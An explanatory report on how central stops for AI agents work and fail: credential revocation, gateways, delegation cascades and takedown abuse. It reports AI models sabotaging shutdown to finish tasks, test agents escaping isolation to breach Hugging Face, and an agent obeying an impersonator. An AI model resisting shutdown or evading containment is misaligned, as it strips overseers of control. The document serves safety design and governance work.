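# Central shutdown mechanisms for AI agents: how they fail and how they are abused

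## What a central stop is and the ways it can go wrong

A central stop is the ability of one party to halt, block or remove many computer systems that it does not run. A card network can block a payment card in every shop, and an app store can withdraw an app from all its customers at once. The same ability now matters for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can run code, edit files, browse the web, send email or place orders, often with little human supervision.

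The model on its own produces only text. The legal scholar Oren Perez gives the example of an email in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The model writes a request to send the email, but nothing is sent until the program that holds the email account carries out the request. That program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures such as closing the account or cutting the connection stop it, whatever the model writes.

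The distinction matters because telling a model to stop is unreliable. In an experiment that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen 2025-generation models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages, made most models resist more. The set-ups were artificial, and in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios the rate of shutdown resistance was only about 16%. That is still too high to rely on the agent's cooperation, and Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter.

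Many of those controls sit in agent infrastructure, the shared services agents rely on: the company that hosts the model, the service that vouches for the agent's identity, the registry that lists it, the gateway that passes its requests to other services, the payment provider and the cloud computing firm. Thousands of agents may depend on the same few providers, so one provider can halt all of them by refusing service. A stop order's scope is the set of systems it affects.

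Much of the literature uses the term "kill switch", usually for something narrower than a central stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines an AI kill switch as something that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. An internal kill switch changes the agent itself, for instance its instructions or trained parameters. The paper calls a kill switch external if it works through the material the agent reads and is meant to make the agent stop. A central stop doesn't have to do either, because it can withdraw something the agent needs.

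### Credentials and revocation

A provider most often withdraws a credential, which is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. A common kind is the access token, which a service issues after checking who is asking. The program then presents the token with each request.

Other credentials use digital signatures. A digital signature is data computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, machine or website, and it is only as trustworthy as its signer.

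Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. Agents often start helper agents and pass on part of their own access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal authority of AI agents, describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the helpers. This is useful against an agent that has spread its work over dozens of others, but revoking the credential at the top of the chain stops every agent below it, harmful or not. Revocation also works only where services check for it, and a service that checks an outdated list will still accept a revoked credential.

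### From request to restart

A stop order passes through six steps on its way from a worry to a halted machine and back.

1. Request: a person or a monitoring program reports that a system ought to stop.
2. Decision: someone judges whether the report justifies a stop, and how wide it should be.
3. Authorisation: the enforcing systems check that the order comes from the stop authority, the person or body whose orders they obey.
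4. Delivery: the order travels to every place where it must take effect.
5. Enforcement: those places refuse the agent's requests, cut its connections or shut it down.
6. Restart: someone decides that the system may run again, and restores it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a working central stop. It is simpler than most because the people who order a halt and the teams whose work is halted share an employer. Control Room tracks the jobs that use models across OpenAI's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) describes the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be halted. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds it marked as terminated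 and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permission checks to avoid repeating them.

Deciding to stop an agent can take far longer than delivering the stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after monitoring found something worrying. The most urgent alerts then went to staff, who had another 30 minutes to check whether the alarm was false. On those figures, an agent could act for an hour before the 35 seconds began. According to 凤凰网, by November the monitoring system could also pause a job directly when the risk was high enough, without a decision by staff.

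An order to stop can also get lost between steps. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, a report for the French site Journal du Geek, Olivier (2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected halt among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. Aviation has a better-measured case of people who do not use their power to stop. When an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and climb away. Pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

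Halting an agent at one provider may leave parts of it running at another, and tasks it has already scheduled or instructions it has already sent may still take effect. In some settings, an abrupt halt is itself dangerous. A chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, and shutting it down suddenly can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Lawmakers give the least attention to restarting. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that seven had binding stopping requirements, but none of the forty fully specified when operation may resume.

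### Missed stops and wrongful stops

A stop can go wrong in two ways. In a missed stop, a harmful system keeps running because nobody ordered the stop, the order did not arrive, or the machines did not shut down when it did. In a wrongful stop, a legitimate system is halted through error, excess or abuse. Wrongful stops often begin with a false positive, an alarm about something harmless.

With a given monitor, reducing wrongful stops tends to increase missed stops, and vice versa. Suppose 10 agents out of 100,000 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 9 of those 10 but also 1 in every 100 harmless ones. Acting on every flag stops 9 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. Now suppose the operator demands stronger evidence, so the monitor flags only 1 in every 10,000 harmless agents but catches just 5 of the dangerous ones. Wrongful stops fall from about 1,000 to about 10, and missed stops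 rise from 1 to 5. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever harmful systems are rare and hard to tell from the rest. The operator needs a better monitor to reduce both kinds of error at once.

The red button beside an escalator shows the same conflict. Anyone can press it without expertise, and it replaces the first five steps with one hand movement. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the escalator and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The trade article *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the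 News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) also puts the delay before staff reached him at more than 22 minutes.

Washington's transit authority had once worried about the opposite error. An emergency stop halts an escalator at once and can throw riders off their feet, so at first the authority did not publicise its stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them. This reduced prank stops but made rescue slower. The authority ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

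Boston's transit authority responded to the Somerville death with a campaign that reminded riders to use the stop buttons. Elevator World (2026) reported that on 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and another rider pressed the button. According to Perez, it took about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a similar case in June, when passers-by stopped another escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing. That person was unhurt. These two rescues are weak evidence that the campaign worked, since riders may have learned as much from news of the death. They also don't show how many people have since stopped an escalator for no reason.

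Signs shift the balance between the two errors, as do London's transport byelaws, which fine anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause. Other measures make a needless stop less harmful. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps to rest over 60 inches (about a metre and a half) so that riders kept their footing. The software counterpart is a pause that loses no work, which lets an operator act on weaker evidence. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 also favours stopping when there is doubt. If staff cannot conclusively show within the half-hour that an urgent alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even though this halts research.

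It is hard to say whether missed stops or wrongful stops are more common with AI. Perez had two language models code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, fraud, deepfakes and similar harms mostly went unstopped for lack of legal authority, and physical harms and incidents involving agents mostly for lack of technical means. The 80% figure shows that missed stops are common, but not that wrongful ones are rare, because a database of harms done by AI systems will rarely include a legitimate service that somebody switched off by mistake.

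### The same conflict in nuclear command

Military planners have long faced this conflict. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado writes that nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authorisation. Scott Sagan credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never dilemma", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan thought the military commands had been asked to do the impossible.

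In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained to a US Senate committee that ensuring nuclear weapons can be fired when ordered can conflict with preventing their use without an order. Giving lower commanders advance permission to fire keeps the arsenal usable if an enemy destroys the capital first, but raises the risk that a confused officer fires without an order. Locks that disable a weapon until someone enters a code reduce that risk, but any added safeguard that might jam could leave the weapon useless when the order is genuine. Feaver also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to build work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. He saw no single best balance and thought it had to be managed as technology and circumstances change.

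For AI agents, the comparison holds best at the steps of authorisation, delivery and enforcement, where the machinery must carry out every order from the right party and none from anyone else. It does not cover the decision itself, because a launch order can satisfy both "always" and "never" and still be a catastrophic mistake. A stop order can likewise be the wrong decision even if it comes from the proper authority, arrives promptly and takes full effect.

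The dilemma is sharpest when the stop mechanism itself breaks. A system fails open if it keeps running when it cannot consult the stop authority, and fails closed if it stops. An escalator with a broken stop button, for example, fails open. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, requests that depend on it are refused until service returns. A fault in the stop can cause missed stops in a system that fails open, but it wrongly stops everything in scope in one that fails closed. Failing closed therefore makes the stop a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it.

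### Four ways a stop becomes a danger

Some harm from stops is accidental. An operator may type the wrong identifier, or a faulty command may reach every machine at once. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in this way. Accidents can happen at any of the six steps, and scope determines how much damage they do. The standard precaution is a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of machines first and to more only if those keep working properly. The drawback in an emergency is that machines later in the sequence keep running until the command reaches them.

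Misuse by the rightful holder is harder to guard against, since the order is genuine and passes every identity check. The escalator prankster is a small example. Everyone present has the right to press the button, so nothing distinguishes the person who presses it for fun. Afterwards it may be impossible to say who pressed it, and in *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997) a Maryland court refused to presume that the escalator's operator was to blame. The holder of a central stop is usually known, and the argument is about whether the holder went too far. One example is the dispute over the US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all users in June 2026.

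Capture means that an outsider gains use of the stop, by stealing a key or by posing as someone with authority. Perez reports that an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A digital signature would have defeated that trick, because the stranger could not have signed without the owner's key, but it would not have helped if he had stolen the key. That case involved only one agent, but an impostor who deceived a central authority could halt every agent in its scope.

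The last danger is an attack that prevents the stop from working. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, the devices that bring the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong, and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. With AI agents, the attacker may be the agent itself, if it can reach the controls meant to halt it. The natural defence is to fail closed, so that disabling the stop also halts the agents. But then anyone who wants to cause disruption can do it by knocking the stop authority offline, without a stolen key or a forged order.

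## Where AI agents can be stopped from one point

Suppose a company's purchasing department uses an AI agent to buy office supplies. The agent depends on five services, each of which can stop some part of it. The department found the agent's program in an online marketplace and runs it on a rented cloud server. The program sends requests to a model that another company hosts, and it signs in to suppliers' systems with access tokens from an identity service. Its traffic passes through a gateway.

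| Stop point | Who controls it | What a stop there halts | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The company that hosts the model | New decisions | The program, and instructions the model has already issued |
| Identity and access tokens | The identity service and the customer's administrators | New sign-ins | Work under tokens that have not expired |
| Gateway | The customer, through the vendor's software | Requests that pass through the gateway | Requests that take another route |
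| Registry or marketplace | The operator of the registry | New installations | Copies that customers have already installed |
| Cloud host | The cloud company or the customer | The program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program on another server |

### The five stop points

The agent can't choose its next action without a model. But its program keeps running and may still carry out an instruction it has already received, such as an order for 200 chairs. It may also switch to another company's model if the owner has set one up as a backup.

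OpenAI's Control Room can halt a job's output from one point within 35 seconds. OpenAI built it for its own research, and it covers training, testing and data processing. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system that has its own way to take a model offline, 凤凰网 reports.

Besides the halt, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls for sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A 2026 Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, adds that training runs have no internet connection, and that a job halts automatically if monitoring finds the model has reached the internet anyway. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

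An identity service can cut the agent off from everything it signs in to, whichever model it uses. In the manual kill switch for agents that the identity company Okta describes, an administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but those it already holds work until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If tokens last an hour, an agent that renewed its token just before the stop can keep using it for most of that hour. Disabling the server also prevents any other agent that relies on it from getting new tokens.

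A gateway can block an agent's next request. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a gateway product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account (a "tenant"). The operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts traffic immediately. The product blocks the agent at the "model proxies", the relays through which a company's agents reach their models, and neighbouring agents reject its requests. It records who ordered each stop, and a Restore command returns the agent to its previous state.

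According to MuleSoft's announcement, a quarantine blocks every proxy at once. According to its manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the quarantine blocks only proxies to which the customer has individually applied the kill-switch policy, and the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. The manual covers quarantine only for single agents, not for the three other scopes. MuleSoft's software flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data, but a person must review the flag before anything stops. The block also requires an exact match with the agent's identifier, so it would miss an agent that had obtained a second identity.

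Removing an agent from a marketplace has the least effect on a running system, because the purchasing department's copy keeps working. Perez found that China's rules on humanlike chatbots require app stores to delist offending apps, but no legal instrument in his survey was directed at the hubs that distribute models. Removing an agent from a registry would have a much greater effect if other services consulted the registry before dealing with an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal registry and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. An agent removed from the registry would then be shut out of each organisation the next time that organisation checked.

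A cloud host can end an agent's program. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that terminates one session of an agent on Microsoft's servers and returns a confirmation with no further detail, which covers only that session. The model remains available to all its users, and anyone with a copy of the program can start it on another server.

Several parties may be able to stop an agent from the same point. Notion, a workspace app, runs agents for its customers, and Notion's *Update agent status* lists more than a dozen reasons for pausing one. Notion can disable the agent, and the customer can do so in the settings for the agent or the whole workspace. Limits can also trigger a pause, for instance when the agent runs out of credit or fails too often.

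All these services depend on processors and electricity. Export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips but not how they are used afterwards. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission to operate. Cutting the power stops the machine, but Perez warns that it may also corrupt the logs investigators need.

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not reverse what it has already done, which Perez calls the blind spot of stopping. The messages it sent, the orders and payments it made, and its changes to records all remain.

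### Stopping an agent that has delegated its work

Suppose the purchasing agent hands tasks to three sub-agents. One compares prices, one places orders and one pays invoices. The finance department has separately authorised the payment agent and uses it to pay its own bills. The payment agent therefore has two principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf it acts.

If an operator ends only the purchasing agent's process, all three sub-agents keep running with the access they already have. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* states that "killing the parent does not recall the children." The operator also has to decide how much of the sub-agents' authority to withdraw, and then withdraw it.

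Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for withdrawing a single delegation. They treat the delegations as a map, G, with an arrow from each party that gives authority to the agent that receives it. An agent may act as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows connects it to a root, the trusted starting point of a chain of authority, such as one of the two departments. If e is the delegation to withdraw, the agents that should stop are

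reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where reach(G) is the set of agents that some chain connects to a root, and the backslash means "leaving out". In practice, a program lists the connected agents twice, once with the delegation and once without it. The agents missing from the second list lose their authority.

A simpler method, called a cascade, stops the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and everything below it. The two methods treat the payment agent differently.

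| What the operator revokes | Agents that lose all authority | Extra agent that a cascade stops |
|---|---|---|
| The delegation to the ordering agent | Ordering | None |
| The delegation to the payment agent | None | Payment |
| The purchasing agent's authority | Purchasing, price comparison, ordering | Payment |
| The purchasing department's root credential | The same three, and any other agents that depend on it alone | Payment |

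A cascade can also stop too few agents. Suppose the ordering agent has passed some work to a delivery agent at a courier company. If the purchasing company's cascade reaches only the agents in that company's records, revoking the ordering agent leaves the delivery agent running without valid authority.

A system that revokes several delegations at once has to remove all of them before it checks which agents are still connected. Suppose both departments withdraw their authority from the payment agent at the same moment. If the system checks each withdrawal separately against the original map, it will find each time that the other department's authority remains, and it will not stop the agent.

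To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent programs. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. A cascade would have wrongly stopped 320 shared agents, all of which their method kept running. This is good evidence that the problem arises in real software, though 25 combinations can't show how often companies share agents this way.

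The rule also assumes that either department's permission is enough. If the company required both departments to approve each payment, withdrawing one approval should stop the payment agent, and the calculation would have to change. The rule doesn't cover how revocations are delivered either, and a service that has not yet received one will keep accepting the old authority.

### Work that outlives its authority

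Even a perfectly chosen revocation can leave actions pending. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that fits the purchasing example. Before the stop, the ordering agent reserves goods with a supplier and queues a message asking another program to complete the purchase. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the process exit. The stop appears to have worked, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote program can pick it up and buy the goods.

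After purchasing's authority is retired, the shared payment agent may keep running on the finance department's authority while still holding half-finished payments for purchasing. Unless someone separates the two departments' work, the agent can use finance's permission to complete purchasing's payments, which Zhu and Wang call laundering authority. Their scheme lets a shared agent continue a piece of work only after a recorded switch to an authority that is sufficient without the retired one.

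The full procedure starts by retiring the root authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then installs a "fence", which checks each action at the moment it would become final and blocks it if it depends on the retired authority. Next, each provider accounts for every outstanding task, token, reservation and message under that authority. It must close each item, move it to another valid authority or show that it became final before the fence was installed. Finally, a coordinator compares the providers' signed reports and checks that every message sent from one provider to another has a matching receipt. Without that comparison, two providers could each truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

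The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. A quiescent result means that the retired authority can produce no new effects at the registered services. Past purchases remain in effect, and agents with other authority continue to operate.

The tests used software versions of these situations, with no connection to real providers. The late action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone and in one run that retired the root without a fence. In both runs that combined the two measures, the fence blocked it. A service can't take part if it offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check its outstanding work, and this may be true of many existing services. The protocol is therefore most useful as a standard for what a complete stop would require.

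### Why broad stops are simpler and do more damage

An operator can revoke the purchasing department's root credential knowing only which credential it is. Revoking exactly one delegation is harder because the operator needs an accurate record of every other delegation, including those that cross company boundaries, and other companies must honour the revocation. Agents create delegations while they work, so the record may be incomplete when the operator needs it.

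A broad stop is sometimes the right one. A thief who has the purchasing department's key may have used it to authorise agents that nobody knows about, and removing one known delegation would leave those agents in place. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent or organisation holds is appropriate when a key has been stolen, but they object to doing so when the operator only wants to end one working relationship.

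The more that agents share, the more unneeded damage a shutdown does. In artificial networks built as a stress test, a cascade wrongly stopped an average of 5.9 agents in one set of networks with 100 agents, and 79.7 in a more densely connected set with 2,000. A company account is broader still, since it may contain agents unconnected to the suspect one. MuleSoft says the older practice of shutting down a "runtime", the shared environment in which agents run, takes every healthy agent there offline and still takes several minutes. MuleSoft is selling the alternative, but the collateral damage follows directly from sharing a runtime.

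Operators often cut off more users than necessary because the shutdown mechanism cannot separate one user from another. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but the company withdrew two models from everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

Very narrow stops fail by stopping too little. Blocking one request does little if the agent tries again a second later, and blocking one session does little if the fault lies in the agent's permanent instructions. MuleSoft's approach is to limit the harm from mistakes, and it estimates that a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime. That may be true of the agent's own state, but Restore can't undo a payment deadline missed during the pause. A supplier may also have sold the goods to someone else.

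### The case for central stops

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what a central stop could add to a target's own defenses. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, with some safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it could not prevent them from trying another target. OpenAI could have halted them all because it controlled the model they used.

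OpenAI would first have had to notice what was happening, because a fast switch is of little use against an attack that nobody has detected. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, reports OpenAI's view that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the company made that judgement when it already understood the event. The same article reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught only 8 of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them.

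Perez's count of past incidents supports the case more broadly, since nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. He took 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, covering 2003 to 2026, and used 80 to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently coded the remaining 1,400, and Perez settled their disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance or by his own reading. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

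The system was stopped in 241 of the 1,213 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in 32. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in the other 34, less than 3% of all the incidents. These stops are the closest to the ones in this section.

In 340 of the other 972 cases, somebody already had a usable stop and did not use it, so those cases do not show a need for a new switch. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist, usually because nobody had the legal authority to impose one. The number of cases attributed to missing legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule, which automatically counts deepfakes and similar content as a gap in legal authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of those 506 cases.

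Some of the judgements are also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the judgement in five. A stop is also hard to define. Perez counts it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, because by then the harm was complete.

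In contested cases, he usually chose the answer less favourable to his thesis, and resolving them the other way raises the no-stop figure to about 86%. The selection of incidents matters more than these choices, because the database collects publicly reported harms and near misses and will seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm.

There is little data on AI agents in particular. Perez classed the systems in only 120 of the 1,213 incidents as agentic, and that group includes self-driving cars and robots. These systems were stopped in 32% of cases, compared with 18% for non-agentic tools. In 30 of the agentic cases there was no technical means to stop the system, and only six of those 30 involved software agents. These figures cannot show how many of the harms a central stop would have prevented.

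### When the agent obeys a stranger

A shutdown mechanism can work correctly even when the wrong person uses it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes an agent that shut itself down and surrendered its privileges to a stranger using its owner's display name.

Many services let users choose their own display names, so a matching name is almost no evidence of identity. The agent also had too much authority, because it judged the stranger's identity, decided that he was entitled to give these orders and carried them out itself. A single mistaken judgement was therefore enough for the orders to take effect.

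Perez recommends checking separately whether a stop command really comes from the person it names and whether that person may order that intervention. Both checks, and the mechanism that carries out the stop, should work independently of the agent. The second check matters because an owner might reasonably let a colleague pause the agent but not delete its files or take control of it.

Commercial systems already separate some of these powers. Under the procedure in MuleSoft's manual, anyone who quarantines an agent must sign in with the required permissions, and the log records who did it. A stranger using someone else's display name could not quarantine an agent, but one with an administrator's password might be able to. Perez points out that giving more parties the authority to stop an agent also gives impostors more people to impersonate. At least five services can interrupt the purchasing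 department's agent, for example, and an attacker needs to deceive only one of them.

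## Takedown notices and false claims

Someone may be able to halt a rival's agent by complaining to the party that controls its shutdown, without having to impersonate that party. A takedown notice is a complaint asking an intermediary, such as a web host, a search engine or a registry, to remove or disable someone else's material or service. If the intermediary believes a false notice, it issues the stop order itself, and the machines carry it out because it comes from the party that controls the shutdown.

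Copyright complaints offer a long record of how takedown notices go wrong. US law has relied on these complaints since 1998. Google and some other companies send copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive where researchers can read millions of them.

### The copyright procedure

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects online companies from liability when their users infringe copyright. In return, a company must promptly remove infringing material once the copyright owner reports it. Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a stranger's blog and sends a notice to the company that hosts it. In a lawsuit over false notices, Google (2023) listed what such a notice must contain. She must sign it, identify her picture and the copy, and give her contact details. She must also state that the information is accurate and that she believes in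 good faith that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner. The perjury clause covers only this last statement, so an owner who wrongly accuses a page of infringement doesn't commit perjury.

The host usually removes the picture before the blogger can respond. The blogger may then send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, he must give his name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days, unless she sues the blogger first. A false notice can therefore keep a lawful picture offline for two weeks, even if the blogger objects on the first day and the sender never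 replies.

The penalty for lying is weak. Section 512(f) lets the blogger or the host sue a sender who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) explains that courts have accepted a sender's sincere belief as a defense, even without a full investigation. The injured party can recover only the losses it can prove, plus legal costs. Such suits occasionally succeed, as in 2004, when a court found that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had knowingly misrepresented a copyright claim to suppress embarrassing material.

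### Why intermediaries remove first

Urban and her colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and senders of notices. Most of the companies said they took material down when they were unsure, and four removed everything senders asked them to. One company described each refusal as "betting the company." Under US law, a host that rejects a valid notice may lose its legal protection and face damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. A host that removes a lawful page risks much less, because its terms of service usually limit what the user can claim. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $150,000 award is an expected loss of $150, more than a host is likely to earn from an ordinary blog page.

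Companies with few notices and loyal users were more willing to reject a claim or ask the sender to withdraw it. At larger companies, the volume of notices makes this hard. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* puts the number of removal requests to Google Search in 2025 at more than five billion. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses in the compliant requests it received between January and June 2026. That rate doesn't show that Bing removed many lawful pages, since a large share of the notices may concern obvious piracy.

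AI has made complaints easier to write. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes 838 reports that the company behind WordPress.com received in six months from a single firm, Enforcity. The firm had used AI to generate notices about material that Automattic did not host. Automattic suspects that such firms are paid for each report they file, valid or not. Enforcity's reports led to no removals, but staff still had to process them.

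### How common false notices are

For their second study, Urban and colleagues took a random sample from more than 108 million requests that companies had passed to Lumen over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Law students and the lead researchers checked the sample by hand and found nearly 30% of the requests questionable. In about 1 in 25, the material at the reported address did not match the copyrighted work, which would mean 4.5 million misdirected requests in the whole set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy.

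A third study examined requests to Google's image search and found that 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of those requests, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary senders. Google told the researchers that it had rejected more than 40% of the image requests.

The "questionable" category is broad, and a vague notice in it may still be about a real infringement. A critique on a University of Akron blog called the study narrow and misleading for this kind of reason. A gift from Google helped pay for the research. The mismatch rate of 1 in 25 is more reliable, though it is a decade old and applies mostly to one search engine.

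YouTube's copyright transparency report for July to December 2023 allows a comparison between senders. Anyone can use YouTube's public web form, while the other two tools in the table have restricted access.

| Tool | Videos removed | Request judged abusive | Request otherwise invalid | Removals leading to a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
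| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

YouTube calls a request abusive if its reviewers think the sender probably lied about owning the copyright. In 2025, abusive requests again made up more than 6% of those sent through the public form. The true share may be higher, because a false claim that fooled the reviewers appears in the table as a removed video. The restricted tools had lower rates of abuse, which suggests that restricting access keeps out dishonest senders, although the users who qualify for those tools may have been more honest to begin with.

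Counter-notices correct few of the errors. YouTube forwarded 21.4% of them to the claimant and rejected 75.8%, for reasons such as a missing address or an explanation that showed no right to use the material. Fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Counter-notices are rarer elsewhere, and only one of the companies and rightsholders that Urban's team questioned received more than a handful a year. Some respondents said users were too frightened to send one.

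### Backdated copies

Shreya Tewari, a researcher on the Lumen project, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use forged originals to try to remove news articles. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) quotes her account of the method. The sender publishes a copy of a genuine article under an earlier date, reports the genuine article as an infringement of the copy, and takes the copy offline once the notice has gone out. The notices came from just 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites. The targeted articles usually concerned allegations of corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct. Tewari counted attempts, some of which will have failed.

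Harvard Law School's *Shine on* describes how someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and filled it with backdated Russian-language posts about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. The posts then served as the "originals" in a takedown notice against a Ukrainian investigative article. Google restored 52,000 deleted links after journalists shared their findings with the company. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) is a first-hand account by a target of the same tactic. Someone had copied the target's article about a public relations firm so that the copy could serve as the "original" in a notice.

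Even a careless false claim can get a page removed from search results. In June 2026 an entity called DRF Corporation told Google that a Press Gazette article about a gambling marketing company was copied from a Reddit post. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that the post was about something else, but Google removed the article from its results at once. Google did not tell Press Gazette, which learned of the removal from search specialists who were following the story. It was the second such removal, and both articles came back within days. DRF Corporation had filed more than 10,000 requests. Section 512 does not require search engines to notify the owner of a page they remove from their results, so a publisher may lose most of its readers without knowing why.

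### Three cases

In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, over false takedown notices against online shops. Google's announcement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, says the notices removed "over 100,000 businesses' websites", but Google's complaint to the court counts more than 117,000 URLs, and a single shop can have thousands of pages, each with its own URL. Google traced the notices to at least 65 accounts and suspected the same people of targeting half a million more URLs.

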